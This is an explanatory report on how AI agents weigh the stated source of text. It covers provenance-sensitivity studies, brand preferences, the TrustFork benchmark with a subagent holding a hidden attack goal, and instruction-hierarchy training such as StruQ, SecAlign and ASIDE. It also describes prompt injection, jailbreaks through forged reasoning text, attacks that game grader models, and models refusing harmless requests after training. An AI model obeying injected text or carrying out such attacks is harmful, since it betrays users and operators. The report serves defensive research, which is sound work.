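| Issues edited after the order | Yes | Demonstration, but attackers exploited a related misconfiguration at Cline | Ignore later edits |
| Start time taken from another event | Yes | Demonstration | Use one event throughout (proposed) |
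| Approvals that didn't match the action | Yes | Demonstration | Sign the exact action and run the stored copy (proposed) |
| TanStack packages | No | Real attack | Separate the caches and remove the risky trigger |
| Grafana Labs' bot account | No | Real attack | Short-lived credentials with narrow permissions |
| Processor signing keys | No | Demonstration | Updates for software flaws, but not for physical access |
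| Resent Google email | No | Real attack | Block this use of Google's alerts |

Many of the fixes bind a label more tightly to what it describes. CodeAnt's proposal ties the permission and the start time to one event, ASU ties a signature to one exact action, and DKIM2 would tie an email to its recipient. If someone moves a genuine label to another event, action or recipient, it fails the check.

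Short-lived credentials help most when attackers can't use them right away. At Grafana Labs, attackers first used the bot's credential more than two days after the malware had exposed it, so a one-hour token would have expired. TanStack's publishing token was already short-lived, but the attackers were inside the workflow and used it immediately.

Other fixes add a check just before the action. ASU compares the details again before it runs anything, and GitHub's held workflows and npm's staged releases wait for a maintainer. This can catch a change made after an earlier approval. But the maintainer has to look at what is waiting, and the hold alone doesn't show whether the code is malicious.

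## How much do stated sources change what language models do?

Even when a harness checks a source label perfectly, it may pass the label to the model as ordinary text, so the label's effect still depends on how the model responds to it. Researchers have measured this effect by changing the stated source while keeping the content the same. They found that an "untrusted" label often changes the model's behavior less than an operator would want, and that a familiar brand name can outweigh the user's request.

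### One statement under two markers

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, gave models 450 tasks that required choosing an agent's next action. They wrote 250 of the tasks and adapted the other 200 from existing tests of tool use. Each task mixes trusted evidence, which points to one correct action, with distracting material. The researchers gave separate scores for the choice of tool and for each of two values that the model passes to it.

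Each part of the agent's action was scored separately because a source may matter to one part and not another. In the running example, a user asks an email agent to send a contract to Alice. A trusted directory gives her address, but an old memory and an untrusted note list other recipients. The address in the old memory is no reason not to send an email, but it conflicts with the directory on who should receive it.

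The main test adds one statement to a prompt that already contains the trusted evidence. In one task, the correct action is to exchange items in an order. The added statement either supports this, by repeating that the request was for an exchange, or competes with it ("Cancel Order, not Exchange Items"). The test uses each statement in two prompts that are identical except that one marks the statement as trusted and current and the other marks it as untrusted and external.

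Across five models, switching the marker changed the model's choice in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. A supporting statement only repeats what the prompt already established, so its source should matter less.

When a competing statement went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of choices went from wrong to right and 1.2% went from right to wrong, so the 5.4% is not an error rate. The marker helped on balance, but the models didn't fully disregard untrusted statements. They made errors in 6.7% of cases before the researchers added anything, 9.5% with an untrusted competing statement and 12.2% with a trusted one. Some of the errors in the trusted case are debatable, since an agent that reads a trusted, current instruction to cancel has some reason to cancel.

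Small shifts in a model's leanings may not show up in its final choice. To detect them, Liao and colleagues also computed a score for the correct answer from the probability *q* that the model gave to each of its tokens:

score = sum over the tokens of [log *q* − log(1 − *q*)]

A trusted competing statement lowered this score by 2.08 on average, and one openly marked as untrusted still lowered it by 1.10, more than half as much.

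The models differed widely:

| Model | Choices changed by the marker, supporting statement | Choices changed by the marker, competing statement | Errors with an untrusted competing statement, no written policy | The same, with a written policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 0.8% | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.1% | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.3% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 6.0% |
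| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0% | 8.3% | 13.7% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.3% | 15.0% | 27.2% | 28.1% |
| All five | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.9% | 9.5% |

Qwen3-4B made about as many errors with a competing statement as without one, whichever marker the statement had. It mostly stuck to the original evidence, so the marker had little chance to affect its answers. A low number in the second or third column therefore doesn't mean that a model ignores sources.

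### What a written policy adds

The prompts in the main test included a policy that allowed current user requests, trusted current records and explicit policies to settle a decision, but not outside notes or old records. The researchers then ran the test again without the policy. With an untrusted competing statement, the error rate was 14.9% without the policy and 9.5% with it.

About two-thirds of that improvement came from Mistral's model. DeepSeek's model did slightly worse with the policy, though the difference could be due to chance. Adding such a policy to a prompt takes almost no effort, but operators should test it on the model they will run.

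The policy doesn't seem to have made the models better at telling sources apart, because it also cut errors with trusted competing statements, from 15.9% to 12.2%, and the marker changed about as many choices with the policy (5.4%) as without it (5.1%). The policy may instead have made the models more reluctant to leave the original task.

### When the good evidence goes missing

An untrusted statement may do no harm when better evidence is also present. In a separate test, Liao and colleagues removed one piece of valid evidence at a time. In one task about an airline passenger's baggage, the current user had authorized two bags, but an old preference was for four. Qwen3-4B chose two bags when it had all the evidence and four without the current authorization. When the researchers also removed the old preference, it chose two again.

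This sequence of right, wrong and right again occurred in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, ranging from 0.5% to 4.1% across four models. So an agent can pass a test in which the records are complete and still act on an unauthorized record when a lookup fails.

The percentage calls for some caution because, without the authorization, four bags is not an absurd guess. A careful agent would ask the user, but the agent in this test had to answer. The researchers also removed all the unauthorized competing items at once, so the results don't show which one caused the mistake. People also disagreed about which items belonged in that group. When three outside annotators relabelled a sample, their consensus matched the original labels 78.9% of the time.

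A larger limit on the whole study is that the source marker was just text in the prompt. No real tool or database delivered the "trusted" statements, and no harness attested to their source. A stranger could type the same marker into a GitHub comment. The study therefore measures how models respond to a description of a source, not how well they track where text really came from.

The main tests also used only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and all of them are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The scores require token probabilities, which closed services may not expose. The researchers deliberately filled the tasks with conflicting evidence, so an agent doing routine work would probably meet such conflicts less often.

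### Which names do models prefer?

A source's name can influence a model even without a "trusted" marker. Names such as the BBC or Amazon have reputations, and models have read a great deal about them in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve mostly small models on news outlets, scientific journals and conferences, and online shops. Each model had to pick the better of two items with equivalent content but different source names. The test controlled for the order of the items, and because their content was equivalent, it couldn't explain a consistent preference for one name.

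Several models had strong preferences, and the larger models mostly agreed with each other. Most favoured left-leaning and centrist news outlets over right-leaning ones. Some preferences were sensible. Papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of their comparisons on health but only 19% on computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

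Other preferences are hard to defend. Some models favoured news sources with fewer followers. Models also reacted differently to an outlet's age and its founding year, even though the two give the same information. Asking a model about its preferences was unreliable, because its stated ranking of sources sometimes differed a lot from the ranking implied by its choices. An operator who wants to know what an agent will favour therefore has to test it on the actual task.

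Khan and colleagues then used real articles from AllSides, a website that presents coverage of the same event from the left, centre and right. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose the article that best met journalistic standards. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them among the articles.

The larger models were more likely to favor a story written from a right-leaning perspective when it appeared under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Outlet names don't explain all of the models' preferences, because the models already tended to pass over right-leaning articles when they couldn't see the source. Showing the names strengthened this tendency.

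Telling the models to set aside their preconceptions about news sources did little to reduce the skew and sometimes increased it. Concrete instructions worked better in another test, in which a model chose among sellers on Amazon. GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when the prompt told it to focus on price. The two tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but telling a model what to look for may work better than telling it to ignore a source's name.

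A model may also give a lookalike address, such as northgate-billing.example, the reputation of the source it imitates. Models usually treated an outlet's name, website and social media handle alike if they were spelled alike. But GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons under its full name and only 53% under its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this reliance on spelling, although they didn't test a fake source.

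The study doesn't establish where the preferences come from and takes no position on whether models should have them. A preference for a good medical journal may help the user. It becomes a problem when anyone can attach the journal's name to a paper, or when the name outweighs evidence the agent could have checked.

### Do the preferences survive in real searches?

In a real search, items from different sites also differ in price, description and quality. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had twelve agent models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, accommodation and scientific papers. A separate model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list.

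Every model favoured some sites and avoided others. All twelve favoured Walmart, and ten favoured Booking.com. Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the agent chose exactly one of the two.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | How often the agent chose the worse item (median) |
|---|---|---|
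| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

These figures overstate the effect of the name alone. The researchers classified sites as preferred based on the agents' own choices, and those sites may have clearer descriptions. To isolate the name, they took pairs of equally suitable items and swapped the source names and web addresses. The same item was more popular when attributed to the preferred source for every model in all three kinds of search, and 33 of the 36 differences were statistically significant.

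The effect on shopping choices ranged from 19 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano to 65 with Llama-4-Maverick. GPT-5.6-Luna's choices moved by 27 points for products, 20 for accommodation and 14 for papers, so newer models still have these preferences.

Agents sometimes used the source to guess at missing information. When a user had set a price limit and a product page omitted the price, an agent might reason that a preferred shop is usually cheap. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both products, the preferred shop's share of choices fell in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with the price barely helped, much like the instruction to ignore preconceptions about news outlets. If an agent's search results lack a fact the user cares about, it would be better for the harness to look it up.

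A model can learn such a shortcut without anyone intending it. Song and colleagues trained three small models to pick the better of two products, each labelled with an invented shop name. In one version, a particular shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples. After training, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products met the request equally well. The models showed no preference when each shop had the better product in half of the training examples.

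Even if the harness confirmed that a page really came from Walmart, the agent would still give the address too much weight.

### When the source is another agent

Brand names also matter when an agent delegates work. An orchestrator divides a job among other agents, called subagents, and decides which of their answers to use. Its harness shows it a short description of each subagent, which may include the model's name, price tier or family (the line of models from one developer).

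*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a benchmark of 1,890 tasks that tests what these descriptions do. In each task, an orchestrator works with four subagents. Three serve the user, and one has a private goal, such as ignoring risks or carrying out an attack. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so every change goes through a subagent it has authorized. The researchers tested 16 systems, built from eight orchestrator models and three harnesses (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi), and obtained 27,826 valid runs.

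In one run, a user wants to free up disk space with an installed cleaning tool whose script deletes every cache directory. The subagents' descriptions swap their model family labels, so a model from another family appears to belong to the orchestrator's. The orchestrator gives that model the job, while the subagent that is actually from its own family only inspects the script. A third subagent checks the work after the deletion.

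The main result is that the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks with truthful family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. The effect on later steps was much smaller. The share of tasks in which the risky answer determined what the system did rose from 18.1% to 25.3%.

Orchestrators also adopted the risky answer, or let it govern execution, in 72.0% of cases where another subagent's evidence contradicted it, averaged across the 16 systems. That average covers every way of displaying identity, including hidden identities, so it doesn't measure the effect of labels.

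### How much of the jump came from the label?

Mao and colleagues attribute the rise from 25.9% to 74.6% to the family labels, but the models behind the labels could have changed too. The benchmark has seven ways of displaying identity, three risky goals and three rules about how many subagents to consult. That makes 63 combinations, and each scenario has 63 tasks, so each combination probably appears only once. Each task uses one of four pools of models. For example, one pool contains one model from the orchestrator's family and three from outside it, while another contains four copies of the same in-family model. A truthful task and its reversed counterpart may therefore use different pools.

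The paper's example for family labels shows the difficulty. The orchestrator is Minimax-M3, and the task involves a backup tool that would leak the user's files. In the truthful version, the risky subagent, in slot A, is the only one from the orchestrator's family, and it just reviews the tool. In the altered version, all four subagents are copies of Minimax-M2.5 but are labeled as outside the family, and the orchestrator has the risky one, now in slot B, set up the system. The pool of subagents and the risky subagent's position both changed along with the label. And because all four subagents had the same family label, the label can't explain why the orchestrator gave the job to B rather than to one of the others.

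According to the paper's caption, the pool changes in such examples, but the paper doesn't break down the 25.9% and 74.6% by pool. The rise appeared in every system the researchers could compare, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The pools could still explain it, because each task kept the same pool design in every scenario and system.

A cleaner experiment would keep the same four models in the same slots, with the same subagent misbehaving, and change only the words the orchestrator reads. The swaps with shops and news outlets did hold the content fixed, and the label alone changed choices. The label probably has some effect on orchestrators too, but the near-tripling is not a reliable estimate of its size.

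### Does proof of identity help?

Mao and colleagues tested whether verifying subagents' labels could keep false ones from misleading an orchestrator. They used one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, in all three harnesses. Before it chose a subagent, software compared each subagent's provider and model with a trusted list, published an attestation and rejected any that didn't match. In a separate trial, the software hid the subagents' identities by replacing their descriptions with neutral letters and removing model names from their answers.

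A judge model scored each run from 0 to 100 on eight measures, where higher is worse. One, terminal harm, is how unsafe the system was at the end. Another, identity authority, is how much the orchestrator assigned work and trust that the evidence didn't support.

| Harness | Measure | Ordinary labels | Attested identities | Hidden identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Terminal harm | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
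| OpenCode | Identity authority | 4.7 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| OpenClaw | Terminal harm | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| OpenClaw | Identity authority | 5.2 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Pi | Terminal harm | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 |
| Pi | Identity authority | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

Attestation raised terminal harm in all three harnesses, although the rise under OpenClaw was tiny. Mao and colleagues explain that attestation keeps the identity cue and makes it more credible, so an orchestrator that already gives a brand too much weight now has proof that the brand is genuine.

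The explanation is plausible because the attestation established only which model was running, while the danger came from the private goal in one subagent's instructions. A genuine model can have a harmful goal, just as a validly signed agent card can describe a harmful agent.

The results only weakly support the explanation that attestation caused harm by making identity more persuasive. If that were the cause, identity authority should also have risen. It rose under OpenCode and slightly under OpenClaw, but under Pi it stayed at 4.5 while terminal harm rose by 2.8 points. The six remaining measures all improved under Pi. For instance, the orchestrator's failure to notice security risks fell from 23.1 to 15.1.

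Hiding identities also raised terminal harm under Pi, to 22.1, and a third intervention, which required a fresh check before every change, raised it to 21.6. Harm rose both when identities were attested and when they were hidden, which should have opposite effects if credibility explains the change. The cause may instead be chance or some side effect of intervening at all. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores. The judge is also imperfect, although it agreed reasonably well with human experts on a sample of 96 runs.

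The trial also doesn't separate tasks whose original labels were true from tasks whose labels were false, and attestation might help in one group and hurt in the other. It tested only one orchestrator, so other models might react differently. The trial also has little bearing on cases where identity settles the question, such as the Discord agent that took orders from an impostor. Checking a stored user ID would have shown that the sender wasn't the agent's owner. TrustFork's orchestrator had to judge whether advice was safe, and the name of the model behind it was poor evidence either way.

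Hiding identities improved 20 of the 24 scores (eight measures in each of three harnesses). The clearest gain was in noticing security risks, where the failure score fell by 6 to 9 points in all three harnesses. The terminal harm score improved only under OpenClaw, and tasks took longer under OpenCode, averaging 270 seconds instead of 153.

An operator can hide model names from the orchestrator and still keep track of them. In the trial, the software recorded which model each letter stood for. A harness could use such a record to decide what each subagent may do, while the orchestrator judges the answers without seeing the names.

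## How are models trained to rank text by where it came from?

Developers label the source of text with ordinary text and also with role markers, which senders normally can't type. They train models to give some role markers more authority than others. This training stops many attacks, but models still often infer who is speaking from how the text sounds.

### What a role marker attests

Without chat training, a language model continues text, so it might follow "What is 1+1?" with another question. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe how early users typed labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" to show the model that an answer should come next. Developers later replaced these labels with special tokens that software inserts.

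The harness follows a chat template, which puts a marker before each message to give its role and another after it to show where it ends. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise issue 412, the one with dana-k's comment. In simplified form, the model receives this sequence:

| Role in the marker | Text inside | Who wrote the text? |
|---|---|---|
| System | Standing instructions | The operator |
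| User | A request to summarise issue 412 | The user |
| Assistant | A call to the issue tracker | The model |
| Tool | The issue and its comments | The tracker, dana-k and other commenters |

Each special token has its own number in the model's vocabulary. If dana-k types the characters developers use to write the marker, a correctly configured harness turns them into ordinary tokens with different numbers. The comment can then contain text that looks like the marker but not the marker itself, so the marker is a server-set field inside the model's input.

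Forged role templates can still influence a model. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites an attack that used them to make a tool's output appear more privileged.

A genuine marker shows only which role the harness chose. OpenAI (2025) explains in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, that developers can send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages. These can include "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. The user role is also a catch-all for data that developers want to show the model. If a harness copies a web page into a user message, the page's text carries the user's marker.

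### OpenAI's chain of command

The Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. The October 2025 version has these levels, from highest to lowest:

| Level | Where its instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or system messages |
| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model, plus some defaults in the Model Spec |
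| User | The person using the application, plus some defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool results, the model's earlier messages, quoted text, images and attached files |

If two instructions conflict, the one at the higher level takes priority, or the later one if both are at the same level. The model should treat any instruction at the lowest level as information. A text's level doesn't indicate whether it is true. A search result has no authority to instruct a model, but it may be the best available evidence about tomorrow's weather.

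A higher level can delegate some of its authority to a lower one. When a user asks a programming agent to add a feature, OpenAI expects the agent to follow the project's README and AGENTS files. The delegated authority can also be limited. In one example, a shop's developer lets a customer's quoted preferences affect the assistant's style but not its decisions, so the assistant can follow a preference for a thank-you in each reply but not one for free shipping.

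The model should ignore other instructions in tool results if they are unrelated to the task, follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk, and ask before doing anything with serious side effects. Suppose a user tells the model to follow a security page on the company's wiki, and the page says to turn off two-factor authentication. The model should check with the user, because someone may have altered the page.

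Pasted text is harder because it arrives under the user's marker. OpenAI asks the model to identify where the pasted part begins and treat it as quoted. It advises developers to put untrusted text in a separate block or a structured format such as JSON so that the model doesn't have to infer where that text begins.

Under the Model Spec, the model should also consider where a file came from. An AGENTS.md file in the current folder likely deserves more trust than a stray text file among the user's downloads. That is a sensible guess on the user's own machine, but in a pull request review, the submitter may have added the AGENTS.md file.

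On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision organised around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The new version lists manipulation by third parties as a source of risk. It also moves the rule about controlling side effects from root to user level, so users can explicitly override it.

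These rules are a target. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and that its released models don't yet fully follow it. This is partly because a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

### Claims that unlock behaviour and claims that ask for caution

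Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action, but the two companies treat sources similarly. Claude trusts Anthropic most, then operators (the businesses that build on Claude), then users, although users keep some protections that operators can't remove. Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool results as information rather than commands.

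Under its constitution, Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, because Anthropic doesn't normally join conversations. Claude should also be wary of trusting unverified text in a user's message more than it trusts the user, even if the text is attributed to the operator.

Claude can be less wary of unverified text that asks for more caution. Suppose the operator's real instructions allow swearing, but a note in the user's message claims to be from the operator and forbids it. Claude can comply, because it would stop swearing if the user asked. If the note tried to allow swearing instead, it would need to come from someone with the authority to allow it.

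The asymmetry works when the user could have made the request anyway. It also applies to a tool's hints about its own safety. But an agent can do damage by not acting, too. If a stranger comments that the security team has suspended all merges, an agent might believe the comment and hold up an urgent fix.

### Training on instructions that conflict

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., OpenAI, 2024) compares language models to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Operating systems avoid this by giving programs different privileges. The paper proposes that models likewise follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict.

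The researchers made training examples with compatible instructions and with conflicting ones. For the compatible examples, they split a request such as "write a poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to satisfy all of them. For the conflicting examples, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. After this training, GPT-3.5 resisted more attacks, including some kinds not in the training data, but it also refused some harmless requests.

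Models also learn a ranking from ordinary chat logs, where the assistant nearly always follows the system message. *When Context Gets Root* describes a loop in which new models train on conversations that earlier models produced. A harness that gives text the wrong marker therefore does more damage with a well-trained model, which has learned to give that marker more weight.

OpenAI returned to the problem with a dataset for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) explains why the hierarchy is hard to teach. A model that ranks instructions correctly may still break a higher-level rule because it can't do the task. Some conflicts between instructions are a matter of judgement, and a model can also earn rewards by refusing too much.

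According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), IH-Challenge uses tasks whose answers a program can check, along with new adversarial examples that it generates during training. For instance, a program can check whether a reply contains a forbidden word, so the reward doesn't depend on another model's grade.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way and tested it on 16 benchmarks, including unfamiliar tasks and attacks by human testers. Its average score rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. It became more helpful on general safety tests and lost little other ability. The remaining failures matter for an agent because an attacker can try many times and may need to succeed only once. The model also scored at the top of an internal test of prompt injection against agents, but that test used a fixed set of attacks.

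*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* offers another way to separate disobedience from lack of skill. The researchers take two text-processing instructions and use a Python program to produce the correct answer to each. For example, if the system message asks for capital letters and the user asks for the words in reverse order, one program capitalises the text and the other reverses the words. The training favours the answer to the system message. Since each answer correctly follows its own instruction, the model can learn only which instruction to follow.

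Tests need a similar precaution. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) covers conflicts between the system and the user and between the user and a tool, and it includes control cases with no conflict. If a model also fails the control, its problem may be a lack of skill or a habit of refusing, rather than a failure to rank the sources correctly.

### Two channels: StruQ and SecAlign

A narrower approach separates only instructions from data. StruQ, a defence from 2024, puts the two in separate parts of the prompt with reserved markers and deletes any imitation of those markers from the data. It also fine-tunes the model on examples, some of which have a command planted in the data that the correct answer ignores. StruQ stopped nearly all simple injections, but attacks that searched automatically for effective wording still often worked.

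SecAlign, from 2025, also shows the model what it should not do. In the recruiter's case, the input *x* is a request to score a CV that contains a hidden command to approve the candidate. The good answer *g* is an honest score and the bad answer *b* is an approval. Training minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( *p*(*g*|*x*) / *r*(*g*|*x*) ) − log( *p*(*b*|*x*) / *r*(*b*|*x*) ) ] )

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and *r* is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change. At the start *p* equals *r*, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes the good answer twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, then with β set to 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22.

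SecAlign can therefore lower the loss both by making the good answer more likely and by making the bad one less likely, while StruQ only made the good answer more likely. The SecAlign paper reports success rates below 10% for the injections tested, including much stronger ones than those in the training data.

Meta released a later version in 2025, built on its Llama models, with a separate message role for untrusted data. During training, the planted commands appeared at varying positions. If they had always come at the end, the model could have learned to ignore the end of the data without learning anything about sources. Ye and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning on roles can teach such shortcuts.

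Results on fixed attacks are a poor guide to how a defence will perform against an attacker who adapts. In October 2025, researchers from several laboratories retested twelve published defences, including StruQ and Meta's version of SecAlign, with attacks designed for each one. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Ye and colleagues also point to human testers who reached a 100% attack success rate against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. A defence can still be worth having, since it makes an attack harder to write.

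### Finer labels

One role marker covers a whole tool result, so dana-k's comment on issue 412 gets the same authority as a maintainer's, even if the harness has a record of which account wrote each comment.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes giving each stretch of text its own privilege number. A lower number overrides a higher one, and there can be any number of levels. A harness could give the maintainer's comment a 3 and dana-k's a 9, and the model would follow the maintainer if the two comments conflicted. The numbers are tags in the prompt, so the harness would have to remove any that dana-k had typed. It would also have to base its own numbers on something reliable, such as an account's permission on the repository.

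A model can't necessarily rank many levels just because a prompt defines them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training for five levels, while earlier published methods covered at most three or four. It builds on the same kind of preference loss as SecAlign, but the loss also depends on how serious a violation is. For example, a tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules is treated as more serious than a conflict near the bottom of the ranking.

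Other researchers have put the label inside each token. A model first turns every token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it can calculate with. Normally the word "delete" starts with the same embedding whether the user or a web page wrote it. Instructional segment embeddings add a learned list of numbers for the source:

new embedding = *e*(token) + *s*(source)

ASIDE, a method from 2025, rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged. The rotation changes each pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) in an embedding to (−*b*, *a*), which preserves the embedding's magnitude and adds no parameters to train.

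Both methods give the model a source label with every word, and a stranger can't change the label by typing. The model still needs fine-tuning to use it. In tests on fairly small open models, both methods separated instructions from data better than ordinary fine-tuning did. ASIDE did so even without attack examples in its training. An operator who rents a model through an ordinary API can't add either method, because both change the model itself.

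After a token's first embedding, the model combines each token with its context, and the text's wording could still influence the output more than its source does.

### The marker or the style?

Ye and colleagues examined this in models that use ordinary role markers. They took text from the web and wrapped identical passages in each of five markers: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state and estimate the role of each token. For a token *t* with internal state *h*(*t*), the score for the user role is:

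Userness(*t*) = *P*(user | *h*(*t*))

The passages were the same under every marker, so the probes could learn only what the markers themselves changed inside the model.

The researchers then ran the probes on 200 real conversations in four open models. When they put users' messages under the tool marker, the messages still scored 76% to 88% for Userness and at most 20% for the tool role. In one conversation, the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct marker, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's.

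The style of a text also affected whether models complied with harmful requests. Ye and colleagues gave six OpenAI models such requests along with invented text that imitated the model's reasoning. The models complied with at most 4% of requests without the imitation. Adding it raised compliance to between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models and to more than 80% for the other three. Absurd arguments in the invented text worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), but rewording the same arguments to remove the model's characteristic style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

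For agents, the more common danger is a tool result that reads like a request from the user. The researchers hid the same command in web pages and varied only the text around it, sometimes falsely attributing the command to the user. In 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when Userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest. The framings with the top 5% of Userness scores all attributed the command to the user. These self-asserted labels moved the model's internal state in the same direction as a genuine marker.

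Ye and colleagues call this role confusion and conclude that current models resist injections mainly by memorising attacks. A model that has learned to treat requests to upload files as suspicious will stop some attacks, but it may also refuse when the user asks for an upload. If it recognised the source of each request, it could follow the user's and ignore the web page's.

The rewording experiment is strong evidence that style matters, but the evidence that the model has no internal boundary between roles is weaker. The probes could learn to tell the markers apart on neutral web text, so the markers do affect the model's state. The text's style outweighed that effect in the direction the probes measured, but a different probe might still find the true marker elsewhere in the model's state. In that case, the information would be present but unused, and further training might help.

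IH-Challenge improved results on unfamiliar tests and against human attackers, which suggests that training can teach more than a list of known attacks. Those scores don't show whether the model learned to read the marker, and Ye and colleagues suggest using their probes to check defences for this. They probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the GPT-5 models they attacked are no longer current.

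They also found that the longer a system message was, the less strongly the model recognized its later tokens as system text. Adding more system markers made no difference, so an operator can't rely on an extra marker to restore the authority of a rule near the end of a long prompt.

### Putting untrusted text in a tool result

If tool results have the least authority, a developer might try to reduce the influence of untrusted text by placing it in a tool result. Researchers tested this in 2026 with models that grade other models' answers. Like the system that scores CVs, these graders have to read text from a party with an interest in the result. The researchers left the grading instructions in the system message and put the answer in a mock tool call, as if the grader had requested it from a tool.

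The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three grading tasks. For each arrangement, they had other models search for text that would get a good grade without a good answer. The mock tool call didn't make any model reliably safer. It usually made the attacks more successful when the task was to mark a maths answer right or wrong. The effect was smaller and varied by model when the task was to score an answer from 1 to 10 or choose the better of two.

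Many successful attacks in the maths task falsely claimed that somebody had already checked the answer. Such a claim may be more believable in a tool result, because tools are usually a good source of facts in a model's training. The role marker then has two conflicting meanings, that the model should not take orders from the text and that the text is likely to be accurate.

A warning without the mock tool call sometimes protected the model better. With GPT-5.4 on the maths task, a quarter of the searches found text that succeeded at least 97% of the time through the mock tool call. Adding warnings to the call lowered the 97% figure only to 86%. When the answer stayed in the user's message and the system message warned against trusting it, at least three-quarters of the searches found no text that succeeded. Warnings didn't help consistently across models and tasks, so a developer would have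 to test one before relying on it.

The results of the attack searches varied widely between runs, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. When the researchers replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with moderate reasoning, the mock tool call no longer made the attacks more successful, although 27% of attacks through it still worked. An earlier check of a similar setup with GPT-4o-mini had found a success rate of only 1%, but it used a simple attack that nobody had adapted to the setup. The mock calls also differed from the file and search tools that real agents use, which a model might treat differently.

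## How can software filter what an agent reads by who wrote it?

Software outside the model can check who wrote each piece of text and remove anything by people the project doesn't trust before the model receives it. The removed text can't influence the model, however convincing its wording. GitHub built such a filter, called integrity filtering, into GitHub Agentic Workflows, its system for running AI agents on a project's repositories. A maintainer describes a task in plain English, such as sorting new issues, and GitHub's compiler turns the description into a GitHub Actions job. GitHub previewed the system in February 2026 and made it generally available on 28 October, as Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*.

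*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, explains why it filters comments by author instead of by wording. A filter that looks for suspicious wording has to keep up with attackers who rephrase their text, and making it stricter blocks more harmless comments. Rephrasing a comment doesn't change its author's relationship to the project.

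### Where the gateway sits

The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on the machine, without the credentials for GitHub's tools. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes a second, trusted container for the MCP gateway, which holds those credentials and starts the tool servers. A request for a project's open issues goes through these steps:

1. The agent calls the tool that lists issues, and the call goes to the gateway.
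2. The gateway forwards the call to GitHub's MCP server, which fetches the issues.
3. The gateway gives each issue an integrity level and compares it with the minimum set for the workflow.
4. It removes the issues below the minimum and passes the rest to the agent.
5. It logs each removal with the author's login, their author association and the reason.

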